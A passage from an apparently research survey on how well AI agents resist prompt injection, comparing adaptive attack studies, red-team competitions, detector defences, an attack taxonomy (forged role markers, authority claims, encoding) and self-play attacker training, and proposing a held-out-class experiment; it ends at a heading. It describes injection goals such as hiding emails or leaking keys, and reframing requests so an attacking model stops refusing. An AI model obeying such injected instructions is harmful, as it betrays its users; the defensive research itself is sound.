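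Detectors, separate models that screen text for attacks, did little better. The search beat three of the four more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

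These results show how often attacks succeed when the attacker makes a large effort, but not how the success rate changes as effort increases. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much work it would take. They also showed the attackers the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger sending an email would not normally see.

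The results are stronger evidence against static testing than for either the structural-flaw or the training-deficit hypothesis. MetaSecAlign's failure is evidence against training on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare it with earlier work on image classifiers, where training produced meaningful robustness only when researchers optimised new attacks as the model trained. MetaSecAlign's failure would be expected under either hypothesis.

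*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted how many attempts an attacker needed to succeed. Its benchmark consists mostly of injections that a deployed browser agent came across on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The study sampled 1,024 tasks and allowed up to 64 attempts per task against each of seven agents. The first attempt replayed the original injection. If an attempt failed, one model studied the agent's run to work out why, and another rewrote the injection. The rewriting model could change the injection's wording, formatting and position on the page, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. An automatic check decided whether the attacker's goal had been met, and the search stopped at the first success.

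| Agent | All goals, first attempt | State-changing goals, within 64 | Answer-only goals, within 64 | All goals, within 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 7.9% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 28.5% | 81.4% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 59.5% | 86.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 83.5% | 96.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 82.1% | 98.0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 90.0% | 96.9% | 95.0% |
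| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 95.4% |

A model's robustness to the original injections, which the attacker tries first, does not reliably predict its robustness to repeated attempts. On the first attempt, the attacker breaks only five or six of 1,024 tasks on both GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2. Within 64 attempts, it breaks 65% of tasks on one and 95% on the other. Sonnet 5 does worse than GPT-5.5 on the first attempt but much better by the end.

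The tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. The attacker broke 284 tasks on all seven agents, although it ran a separate search for each agent. It broke about 314 on Sonnet 5, so roughly 90% of the tasks that Sonnet 5 failed were ones that every other agent failed too. If failures on different agents were unrelated, the figure would be about 40%. A single value of *p* for each agent would therefore fit these data badly.

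### How the odds change from one attempt to the next

Chen and colleagues report that attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had succeeded on 4.00% of tasks after one attempt, 78.91% after eight and 93.55% after 64. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, the figures would be 28% after eight attempts and 93% after 64. The match at 64 is a coincidence, because the actual success rate per attempt was not constant. From the second attempt to the eighth, each attempt succeeded on an average of about 19% of the remaining tasks, nearly five times the initial rate. From the ninth attempt on, the average fell to about 2%.

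The early jump shows that feedback greatly helped the attacker. The data do not show whether progress later slowed because the remaining tasks were harder or because the attacker was running out of new approaches. About 66 tasks survived all 64 attempts, so at most 6.4% of tasks are resistant to this attacker.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a detector that screened each page before the agent read it. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, but the attacker still succeeded on 60.35% of tasks within eight attempts, 69.63% within 16 and 84.18% within 64, and the success rate was still rising when the test ended. The detector raised the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, counting a failed search as 64. It also reduced the share of attack-free tasks that the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%.

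Tests with and without safeguards therefore belong on separate curves. Claude Opus 5's browser result with Auto Mode on is one point on the curve for the whole system, and it does not show how quickly an attacker who adapted to Auto Mode would progress.

The largest public test with human attackers suggests a different pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI laboratories and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. Excluding exact duplicates, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

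The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants saw the conversation up to the injection and knew which action to trigger. The organisers asked for the vendors' extra filters to be switched off, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because real attackers would usually know less.

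They plotted each model's total successes against total attempts and found roughly straight lines, which they take as confirmation that even the more robust models remain susceptible under sustained pressure. The lines do show that participants hadn't run out of successful attacks, but show little about the resistant fraction, because the total includes repeated successes in the same scenario. A participant who finds one weak scenario and keeps attacking it with slightly different texts also produces a straight line, even if every other scenario is unbreakable.

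The share of scenarios broken is more informative. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, but they broke Opus 4.5 in only 13, after about 12,000 attempts, or an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and each scenario received the same number of attempts, about 30 of the 37 would be expected to break. Much of Opus 4.5's weakness was therefore concentrated in a minority of scenarios, though participants could choose where to spend their time, which may explain some of the gap. Some of the other 24 scenarios may have been impossible to break, while others may have needed more work.

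The competition also shows why attempts are rarely independent. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. About one in 200 new attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded. Finding a working injection is thus much harder than reusing one. This helps explain why several of the lines steepened after thousands of attempts, perhaps when participants found a good strategy and reused it.

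An attacker who can rehearse sends the victim only the finished injection. The 64 attempts in a laboratory may then correspond to a single email in the victim's inbox, in which case blocking senders after several suspicious messages would not help. If the attacker can't rehearse, the success rate should rise much more slowly with the number of attempts.

### Opus 5 at one attempt and at fifteen

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, gives a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the rate for fifteen would be 3.0%. Rounding alone does not explain the gap, because even a first-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. Chance could explain it if the test was small.

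If the gap is real, one mixture that fits both figures has about 3% of scenarios breaking with a probability of 6% on each attempt, while the other 97% never break. The curve would then level off just above 3%. But the figures also fit mixtures in which many of the apparently resistant scenarios have a small chance of breaking, and in those the curve would keep rising. Because two points can't show where the curve ends, a further measurement at several hundred attempts would be much more useful than a more precise figure at one attempt.

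The meaning of the gap also depends on what the attacker did between attempts. If the fifteen attempts replay attacks from a stored collection, the result shows how Opus 5 handles a varied set of older attacks, some of which its developers may have trained against. If the attacker instead revised each attempt to make the next, the result is much more impressive, because the attacker had fourteen chances to learn and gained less than blind repetition would have. Opus 5's curve would then be quite unlike the steep early rise that Chen and colleagues found for Flash-Lite.

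Researchers use both kinds of test. Dziemian and colleagues stored 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and found from them that attacks that beat the most robust models tend to work on the others too. They also mention that developers have used Shade, a trained attacker from Gray Swan, to evaluate frontier models. A success rate after fifteen attempts would measure something different for the stored attacks than for a trained attacker, even if both were labeled "ASR@15".

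On either reading, the 2.0% is not directly comparable with the 30.66% that Chen and colleagues found for Sonnet 5, because the models, scenarios, attackers and numbers of attempts all differ. The capability-deficit hypothesis predicts a low figure for a very able model such as Opus 5, but so does the training-deficit hypothesis if Anthropic trained the model against such attacks.

### What counts as a success

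Chen and colleagues separate goals that only change the agent's answer from goals that change the state of an application, such as by altering files or sending messages. Success rates for the two differ most for the agents that resist best. Within 64 attempts, the attacker reached 40.57% of answer-only goals against Sonnet 5 but 7.90% of state-changing goals. Against Kimi K2, the figures were 97.00% and 91.41%.

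One possible reason is that changing an answer is closer to what web pages legitimately do. A user who asks for a summary or a recommendation wants the page to influence the answer, and it may be unclear where information becomes manipulation. Sending a file to a stranger more obviously departs from the user's request. The state-changing goals are therefore probably closer to the unambiguous scenarios required for a fair test of the hypotheses. Developers may also have trained their models more heavily against harmful actions than against slanted answers, which would produce the same difference.

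Even so, 7.90% is higher than the 5% in the structural prediction from the previous section, and the attacker needed only 64 attempts. This supports the strong structural claim for one model from 2026, but it is little evidence that the rate will stay there in later models, as a failure floor requires.

The way a test defines success can affect the success rate as much as the attacker's goal does. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models pages with their original injections and told them to finish the task without pausing for confirmation. Another model then judged whether the response or the tool calls had followed the injection. Sonnet 5 followed the injection on at least 19.74% of pages, about ten times its first-attempt rate in the adaptive test. The rate is probably higher partly because an agent can start to follow an injection without achieving the attacker's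 whole goal, and partly because the instruction not to pause made the agents less careful.

That experiment included newer models that the adaptive test left out. GPT-6 Astra followed the injection on at least 1.59% of pages, Claude Fable 5.1 on at least 12.66% and Claude Opus 5.5 on at least 15.83%. This ranking might not hold against a determined attacker. Sonnet 5 followed far more of the original injections than GPT-5.5 but resisted the adaptive attacker much better.

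The Arena's success rates, by contrast, understate how often agents carried out harmful actions, because an attack usually counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. Robust models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. Requiring concealment is sensible, since a user who notices an attack can sometimes limit the damage. But completing the user's task isn't evidence that the agent resisted the attack. In the test with the detector, the agent completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 cases where an attacker changed an application's state.

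### When a search finds nothing

A failed adaptive search is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the fault may lie in the search. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Its method trains a model to respond to text containing an injection as it would to the same text without one. On AgentDojo's static attacks, the method reduced the success rate against Google's Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the model still completed nearly as many ordinary tasks.

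Dhouib and colleagues then tried an adaptive attacker called PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to improve its injections. In most combinations of model and defence, PISmith never received any reward. Without a reward, the training signal doesn't distinguish near misses from complete failures, so it can't guide the attacker toward better injections. Dhouib and colleagues did not count these runs as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to static attacks.

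Suppose one in 100,000 of an attacker's initial candidates would work, and the attacker tries 10,000 of them. It has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, even though a single success might have made its success rate rise rapidly. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by giving credit for partial progress. Their check reported which parts of the attacker's goal each attempt had met, and the search concentrated on the most promising lines of attack.

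The record of a similar method also justifies caution about the static result. In the same static test on Gemma, attacks against SecAlign++, a rival training method, succeeded 1.1% of the time, almost the same rate as against RAISED. Nasr and colleagues broke MetaSecAlign, which comes from the same line of work as SecAlign++, 96% of the time. RAISED may well be more robust, because it trains on different data with a different objective, but a static rate of 1% is no evidence of that.

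The attacking model may also refuse to write injections. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this can happen with safety-trained models, and describes presenting the work to them as a defensive security test. A tester who overlooked such refusals could overestimate how well the target resists injection. The study also averages scores over repeated trials because the target doesn't always respond to the same injection in the same way.

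*On Task, Off Track* (2026) points out that searching for better ways to achieve one attack goal doesn't show that an agent resists others. It focuses on goals close to the user's own task. For example, an agent that always refuses to send files to strangers might still change one important fact in an otherwise accurate summary.

Other attackers can provide a check on the search. Kurakin and colleagues found that an existing attack tool broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while their own attacker broke 6. In a selected set of cases from Nasr and colleagues, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

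That comparison gives a rough idea of how much a failed search should count. If a search misses 31% of the cases that people can break, then it is 0.31 times as likely to fail on a breakable case as on an unbreakable one. Someone who began with even odds that people could break a case should still put the chance at 24% after the search fails. For an attacker like PISmith, which found nothing in most of the combinations it tried, that ratio is probably much closer to 1, so its failure should hardly change anyone's mind. A tester can estimate the ratio by running the same search on a model already known to be vulnerable, where any failure is due to the search.

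## Whether robustness carries over to new kinds of attack

An attacker who revises a failed injection usually rewords something that nearly worked, so several hundred attempts may all rely on one or two techniques. A model that withstands them could still fail against a technique the attacker never tried. Testing the model on unfamiliar techniques is therefore a good way to find out what it has learned. If the email agent protects the tax documents because it has learned that a stranger has no right to them, it should still protect them when the stranger begs, impersonates an administrator or writes in French. It should stop resisting attacks that don't resemble the ones it has seen if it has only memorised what attacks look like.

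Of the three hypotheses, only the capability-deficit hypothesis predicts that robustness will carry over to techniques unlike those in the training data.

### What makes an attack new

Rewording an injection or moving it from an email to a web page does not make it new in this sense. In their taxonomy, PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis classified injections by construction, meaning how the text gets the model to comply. They set aside how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording.

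PIAtlas is based on a simplified account of six decisions that a model makes between reading a text and acting on it. Each class of attack interferes with one decision by changing one part of the text.

| What the attacker changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Overriding the user's request, or presenting the attacker's goal as a step in it |
| The apparent source | Imitating the tags and markers that show who is speaking |
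| How easy the text is to read | Encoding it, or switching language |
| The reason to comply | Claiming authority or urgency |
| The situation | Role-play, fiction or a game |
| The form of the response | Demanding a fixed format, or starting the answer for the model |

Damianakis and Psounis divide their six classes into 34 techniques and more than 130 sub-techniques. They call the coverage of the classes a falsifiable hypothesis, and they found some independent support for the divisions. They instructed a text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers, to represent how each attack template works rather than what it is meant to obtain. The resulting groups agreed with the taxonomy about halfway between chance and a perfect match. The classes seem to reflect real differences between attacks, but the boundaries between them are blurred.

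Attackers also mix classes. The median template in public datasets combines three techniques from two classes, so an attack may be new only in how it combines known techniques. The usual agent benchmarks contain two to four of the six classes. In LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack a defended email agent, participants favoured the classes that benchmarks underrepresent. A model can therefore do well on a benchmark without being tested on the techniques that a determined attacker would choose.

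### The weakest class

Because the attacker chooses the technique, strength against one class does not make up for weakness against another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model survives the best attacker in 99% of scenarios for five of the classes and in 40% for the sixth. Its average is 89%, but an attacker who settles on the sixth class succeeds 60% of the time. If R(*c*) is the share of scenarios that the model survives when the attacker may use only class *c*, then

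share surviving all classes ≤ min over *c* of R(*c*)

A test that omits the class of attack the model resists least will overstate robustness, however strong its other attacks are. The share of scenarios that withstand every class can also be lower than the model's lowest score on any single class, because different classes may break different scenarios. If six classes each break a separate 10% of scenarios, only 40% remain unbroken, even though the model resists each class 90% of the time.

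*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives a real example from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 60% of one set of tool-use scenarios, the model withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker. That fell to 36% when the attacker had to use turn injection, a way of faking a text's source. If both attackers had the same number of attempts, the general one missed a working attack in at least 24% of the scenarios. The general attacker could also have used turn injection, so it presumably spent its attempts on other methods.

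Damianakis and Psounis took these figures from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a newer model. In a review of that report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complained that it often gave scores without making clear what they meant, and accused Google of choosing different measures for different comparisons so that Argon always beat its predecessors. These complaints are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages. But choosing measures to make Argon look better would not easily explain why a narrower attacker did better than a general one against the same model, Flash.

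If the flaw is structural, turn injection should work well, because it exploits the presence of role markers in the same stream as everything else. But the result would be the same if Google's training had included few attacks of this kind. Google says that Argon significantly outperforms Flash on all its injection tests. It would be more useful to know how often Argon resists an attacker restricted to turn injection, because that would show whether training had fixed this weakness in a model of the same general design.

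### Counting techniques as well as successes

Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI to break a model in as many different ways as possible, whereas most automated attackers aim for the highest attack success rate. For each scenario, an LLM writes one injection for every sub-technique in PIAtlas, 132 in the version they used. When an injection fails, the LLM diagnoses the failure from a record of the agent's run, then writes up to three variants that use the same sub-technique. Including one stock injection at the start, AutoPI makes at most 529 attempts per scenario, and it normally stops at the first success.

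Alongside ASR, Damianakis and Psounis report coverage, the share of classes, techniques or sub-techniques that produced at least one success anywhere in the benchmark. Because an attacker may intend one technique and write another, they ignored intentions and had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful text three times, without knowing which attacker wrote it. A label usually counted if two of the three runs agreed.

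An attacker can have a higher attack success rate (ASR) than another but cover fewer techniques. The main target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, on the AgentDojo benchmark. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios, while AutoPI succeeded in 42.9% with the same amount of compute. AutoPI's successes covered 31 of the 34 techniques, while Climbing the Hill's covered 21, even in a longer run. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority, about as many presented the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task, and 95% argued that the agent had an obligation to comply. A developer who trained a model on these successes would give it hundreds of examples of those three techniques and few examples of most others.

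AutoPI's lead is smaller than these figures suggest. Coverage grows with the number of successes and with the number of techniques in each text. AutoPI's instructions and the labels used to score it also both come from PIAtlas. With 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, compared with 16.5 for Climbing the Hill and 20.4 for a third attacker, PIMiner. Over the full set of scenarios, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI on a measure of textual diversity that does not use the taxonomy.

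Coverage also doesn't measure how often a technique works, so one that succeeds once in 949 scenarios counts as much as one that succeeds in half of them. But it can reveal when a defence makes attacks rarer without stopping any technique from working. Damianakis and Psounis cite such a result from ASPIRE, another attack system. Three defences, including Spotlighting and MELON, removed between 7% and 19% of the distinct vulnerabilities that ASPIRE had found, but none reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

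On Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer and more robust model, AutoPI broke only 6 of 97 scenarios. Those six successes spanned five of the six classes, but a few easy scenarios would explain this more simply than a slight weakness to every class. The stock injection alone broke four. Another attacker, AutoDojo, also broke four, each time by stating the goal plainly, without any trick. If a plain request is enough, the technique hardly matters, and the question is why the model treated the action as acceptable. Such failures provide little evidence about whether robustness carries over from one class to another.

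### Whether more attacks make a better defence

Damianakis and Psounis argue that developers should train models on a wide range of attacks, but they did not train a defender to test this. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did train defenders, and found that training against the more successful of two attack tools usually produced the weaker defence.

RL-Hammer and PISmith both use reinforcement learning to train an LLM to write injections. He and colleagues ran each tool on 560 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal, and kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the combinations and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. On Llama-3.1-8B the tools' success rates were closer, at 27% and 25%.

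He and colleagues then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the actions it took when the same material contained no injection. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested the trained models on 40 combinations from a different benchmark, using three attacks absent from training: a fixed one that imitates chat formatting and two adaptive searches. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

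| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but the differences are mostly small. All but one of the four gaps amount to only one or two tasks, and even the largest, between 19 and 11, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two figures came from independent samples. If the two tools' attacks were equally useful for building defences, there would still be about a 63% chance that one tool or the other looked worse in at least three of the four comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that having more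 successful attacks does not guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are less useful for building one.

Lower usefulness could also explain the largest gap, since an agent that completes fewer ordinary tasks may also complete fewer of the attacker's. After reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 55% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61% after training on PISmith's and 62% before any training. This explanation does not fit Llama-3.1-8B under reinforcement learning, where the model trained on PISmith's attacks was both less useful and slightly less robust.

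He and colleagues suspect that RL-Hammer and PISmith find a few strategies and repeat them. Both tools reward variety in wording, but an attacker can earn that reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To test this, He and colleagues had an LLM describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. They compressed the descriptions into a short list of basic strategies, asked another LLM to grade how fully the list explained a set of unseen attacks, and rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1.

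This score should rise as a tool collects more attacks if the tool keeps discovering strategies that matter elsewhere. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the early stages. PIPETTE, the researchers' own tool, gives the attacker a bonus for a success that the current list cannot explain. Its scores on the same two models reached about 0.60 and 0.77. All the unseen attacks in this comparison imitate chat formatting, so the score measures progress towards that one kind of attack, not the whole of PIAtlas.

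Adaptive attackers succeeded in 0% to 10% of AgentDojo tasks against models trained with the full PIPETTE method, and the models lost little of their ordinary usefulness. He et al. changed both the attacks and the defender's training, teaching the defender to reason about the task and correcting individual tokens instead of grading whole runs. The low success rates therefore cannot be due entirely to the variety of attacks.

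Narrow training sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis report that after another group added attacks clustered on two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which says that early versions of the model, after training to recognise injections in tool results, became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the chat. A model that had learned whose instructions count should not have become more vulnerable to injections in pasted text, so those versions seem to have partly learned where attacks appear.

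### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

A fixed collection of attacks goes stale as soon as the model has learned to resist it. For GPT-Red, OpenAI used self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models learn at the same time. One round has seven steps:

1. The training program draws a task, with its conversation and files, and picks a defender.
2. It chooses a place for the injection, usually a tool result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as posting a secret key to an outside address. The attacker also sees some context, such as the user's last message.
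3. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, studies what happened and revises. When it is satisfied it submits a final version, and the program discards the trials.
4. Automatic checks look for cheating, such as an edit to text that no outsider could reach. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program puts the final injection in the chosen place and lets the defender carry on from there.
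6. The attacker earns a reward if the injection achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task, so it cannot win by refusing everything.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker's success rate dipped whenever a defender learned to resist its current strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and produced more elaborate forgeries only later in training. With a single defender, it tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, the same fault that He and colleagues found in RL-Hammer and PISmith. Adding defenders with different weaknesses made it probe each one. Attacks that an early version had found against one of nine models did not always work when OpenAI ran them on the other eight.

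One of OpenAI's smaller experiments separates the effects of training and capability better than a comparison of releases can. OpenAI trained the same small GPT-5-series model separately against three attackers: an LLM that did not learn, a similar one that could test its drafts on the defender, and one that learned through self-play. The model trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and finished most robust on tests kept out of training. Since general ability was the same at the start of each run, the difference came from the attacks. This favours a training deficit over a capability deficit, though the tests covered only direct injection.

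OpenAI then mixed GPT-Red's attacks into the training of GPT-5.6 and checked how far the benefit spread. It withheld material in several ways:

- It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half.
- It withheld one dataset from each domain, such as web search.
- It withheld the whole domain of agentic coding, where the model works with files and software tools.

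GPT-5.6's resistance rate on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The low scores are less alarming because some of the tests use attacks chosen for their strength, and OpenAI says that grading errors and ambiguous cases keep some scores below 100% for any model. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same source, and close to half of the attacks on the hardest test still succeeded or were graded as successes.

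Two further tests used scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. In the first, OpenAI replayed the human participants' attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. That result includes one grading error that a person corrected. In the second, GPT-Red had access to the model and made new attacks on the same kind of scenario, which succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a skilled attacker with different methods might do better. OpenAI also notes that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red has not explored.

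None of these tests withheld a construction. OpenAI says the withheld material included classes of attack, but it divided that material by strength, dataset and domain. In PIAtlas's terms, a coding task brings a new setting and perhaps new goals, but the injection inside it may use the same constructions, such as forged markers or false authority, that GPT-5.6 had encountered in web search. The results show that robustness carried over incompletely to new settings and stronger examples. They don't show whether it would carry over to a construction GPT-5.6 had never encountered.

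Its most dramatic gain was on direct injections that forge the model's own reasoning, where robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 had very likely seen similar attacks before, because GPT-Red generated the test attacks and had used the same technique during GPT-Red's own training. The gain shows how quickly training can close a gap once the developer knows about it. OpenAI also says that GPT-Red has had less practice with images and with attacks spread over several turns, so these are the obvious places to look for remaining gaps.

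### Attacks that work on many models

Participants in the Arena attacked models from several developers, and Dziemian and colleagues ran successful attacks on each model against the others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken the weakest models rarely worked on Opus 4.5.

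These transfer rates are high, since even on the most vulnerable model a fresh attempt succeeded only 8.5% of the time. A rate of 100% was unlikely because successful attacks often failed when repeated on the same model. With only 44 attacks, each rate is uncertain by 12 to 15 percentage points in either direction. The attacks are also not independent, since they all come from the minority of scenarios in which participants broke Opus 4.5. Those scenarios may have been easy to attack on every model, which would account for some of the apparent transfer. Researchers could estimate how much by taking attacks that failed on Opus 4.5 in the same scenarios and running them on the other models.

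Dziemian and colleagues also found strategies, which they call universal attacks, that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. They interpret this as a sign of a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. That interpretation is reasonable, because when the same text works against models from competing companies, the first explanation to consider is a cause the models share, and they all receive instructions and data in one stream.

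But their developers also train on much of the same public text and rank system, user and tool messages in similar ways. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all report results on the Arena's own scenarios. The most used benchmarks cover only part of PIAtlas, so several companies could easily overlook the same techniques. Shared gaps in training would then produce the same universal attacks.

The lopsided pattern of transfer is about equally likely whether prompt injection is a structural flaw or a training deficit, so it does not help to choose between them. Suppose that every attack has a strength, every model has a threshold, and an attack works when its strength exceeds the threshold. Any attack that breaks the most robust model will then break the others, and most attacks that break the least robust model will fail on the most robust one. This would happen whether the thresholds reflected training,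 general ability or the limits of a design.

OpenAI later reran the participants' attacks on GPT-5.6, which still reads instructions and data in one stream, and none of them succeeded. A model of the present design could therefore lose the shared weakness that those attacks exploited. A defender of the structural explanation can reply that the attacks were only examples of the weakness, and that new ones will exploit it in other ways. That may be true, but showing it would require new attacks on GPT-5.6 and later models, since the transfer rates from the competition are not evidence for it.

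GPT-Red's attacks on one defender often depended on that defender's peculiarities, at least in the early version that OpenAI examined. One common flaw may therefore not explain every successful attack. This is compatible with the Arena results, because OpenAI's training rewarded tailored attacks, while Arena participants had every reason to try a successful trick on the next model. Models probably have both common and individual weaknesses, and a developer that trains only against the common ones will leave the individual ones open to an attacker who can practice beforehand.

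### A test that withholds a whole class

A clean test of transfer would keep one attack class out of training and then attack with nothing else. The experimenter would start from one model and make three copies. One gets no training against injections. The second trains on attacks from all six PIAtlas classes. The third trains on five classes, with extra examples from those five so that the total stays the same. Let A₀, A₆ and A₅ be the success rates of an attacker who uses only the withheld class against each copy. The share of the benefit that carries over is

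T = (A₀ − A₅) / (A₀ − A₆)

If the rates are 60%, 10% and 20%, T is 0.8, and the model gained most of the protection without seeing any examples of the withheld class. If A₅ is 50% instead, T is 0.2. A negative value would mean that training on the other classes made the model more vulnerable to the withheld one, as in Anthropic's early versions of Opus 5.5. The experimenter should repeat this six times, withholding a different class each time, because a high value for disguised text would not imply a high value for forged role markers.

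Keeping a class out of the training data is hard because typical attacks combine techniques from two classes. The experimenter has to remove every training example that contains any of the withheld class, using labellers who see only the text. The attacker's output needs the same check. Damianakis and Psounis found that an LLM told to use one technique sometimes uses another, and an attack from a familiar class would make T look too high. The original model was also trained on public web text about prompt injection, which can't be undone, but all three copies share that training, so it does not bias the comparison between them.

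The attacker should adapt to each copy separately, with the same budget, and should not be the tool that generated the training attacks. In every scenario, a careful person should know what to do. Some scenarios should contain instructions that the agent ought to follow, such as an email that the user has asked it to act on. Without such instructions, a model could score well by ignoring every instruction outside the user's message. That rule would carry over perfectly to all six classes, but following it requires no understanding of who is speaking.

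The test also needs more scenarios than He and colleagues used. An experimenter needs about 200 independent scenarios for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 10% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. With 40 per copy, the experimenter would miss the same difference about three times out of four.

Running the test on increasingly capable models would help distinguish a capability deficit from a training deficit. If robustness depends on capability, A₀ should fall towards zero in the more capable models, and T should approach 1 while there is still a gap to measure. If robustness depends on targeted training, A₀ should stay high and T should depend on how varied the other five classes were. A low T would fit a training deficit and a structural flaw equally well.

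To tell a training deficit from a structural flaw, the experimenter would have to continue after the first result by adding the withheld class to the training, letting attackers search for anything that still works, adding that too, and recording how many attempts each round takes. If the number of attempts rose beyond any realistic budget, that would favour a training deficit. If it stayed level after many rounds, that would favour a structural flaw. OpenAI already has most of what this requires in GPT-Red and its training environments. It would need to sort the attacks by how they are constructed before training begins, and have an outside attacker do the testing.

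## Failure rates across model size and capability

The capability-deficit hypothesis predicts that a fixed attacker will succeed less often against more capable models, even without targeted training. The strong structural claim predicts that the attacker's success rate will stop falling before it reaches zero. Researchers have tested dozens of models against the same sets of attacks, but those models differ in much more than capability.

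### Variables that change together

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Its general capability is how well it does on tests that contain no injections. Its thinking time is the amount of reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, and its robustness training is what its developer did to make it resist attacks. These properties can vary separately. A small recent model may be more capable than a large old one, and the same model can write a hundred tokens of reasoning or ten thousand.

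Developers usually change several things at once between model releases. If a new release is both more capable and better trained than its predecessor, further testing of those two models will not show which change made it more robust to prompt injection.

Ability also affects whether a hijacked agent can do what the attacker wants:

ASR = Pr(agent tries to obey) × Pr(it manages, given that it tries)

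In a hypothetical example, a weak model tries to obey 60% of injections but completes only 30% of those attempts, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 18%. A stronger model tries to obey 30% and completes 95% of those attempts, for an ASR of 28.5%. Attacks succeed more often against the stronger model, even though it tries to obey half as many. Researchers who study small models can easily mistake failure to carry out an injected instruction for resistance to it.

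A study can hold the attacker fixed by giving the same adaptive attacker the same budget against every model, or by using the same static attacks on all of them. Most of the studies below use static attacks, which favour newer models because their developers may have trained on similar texts.

### Capability scores and attack success

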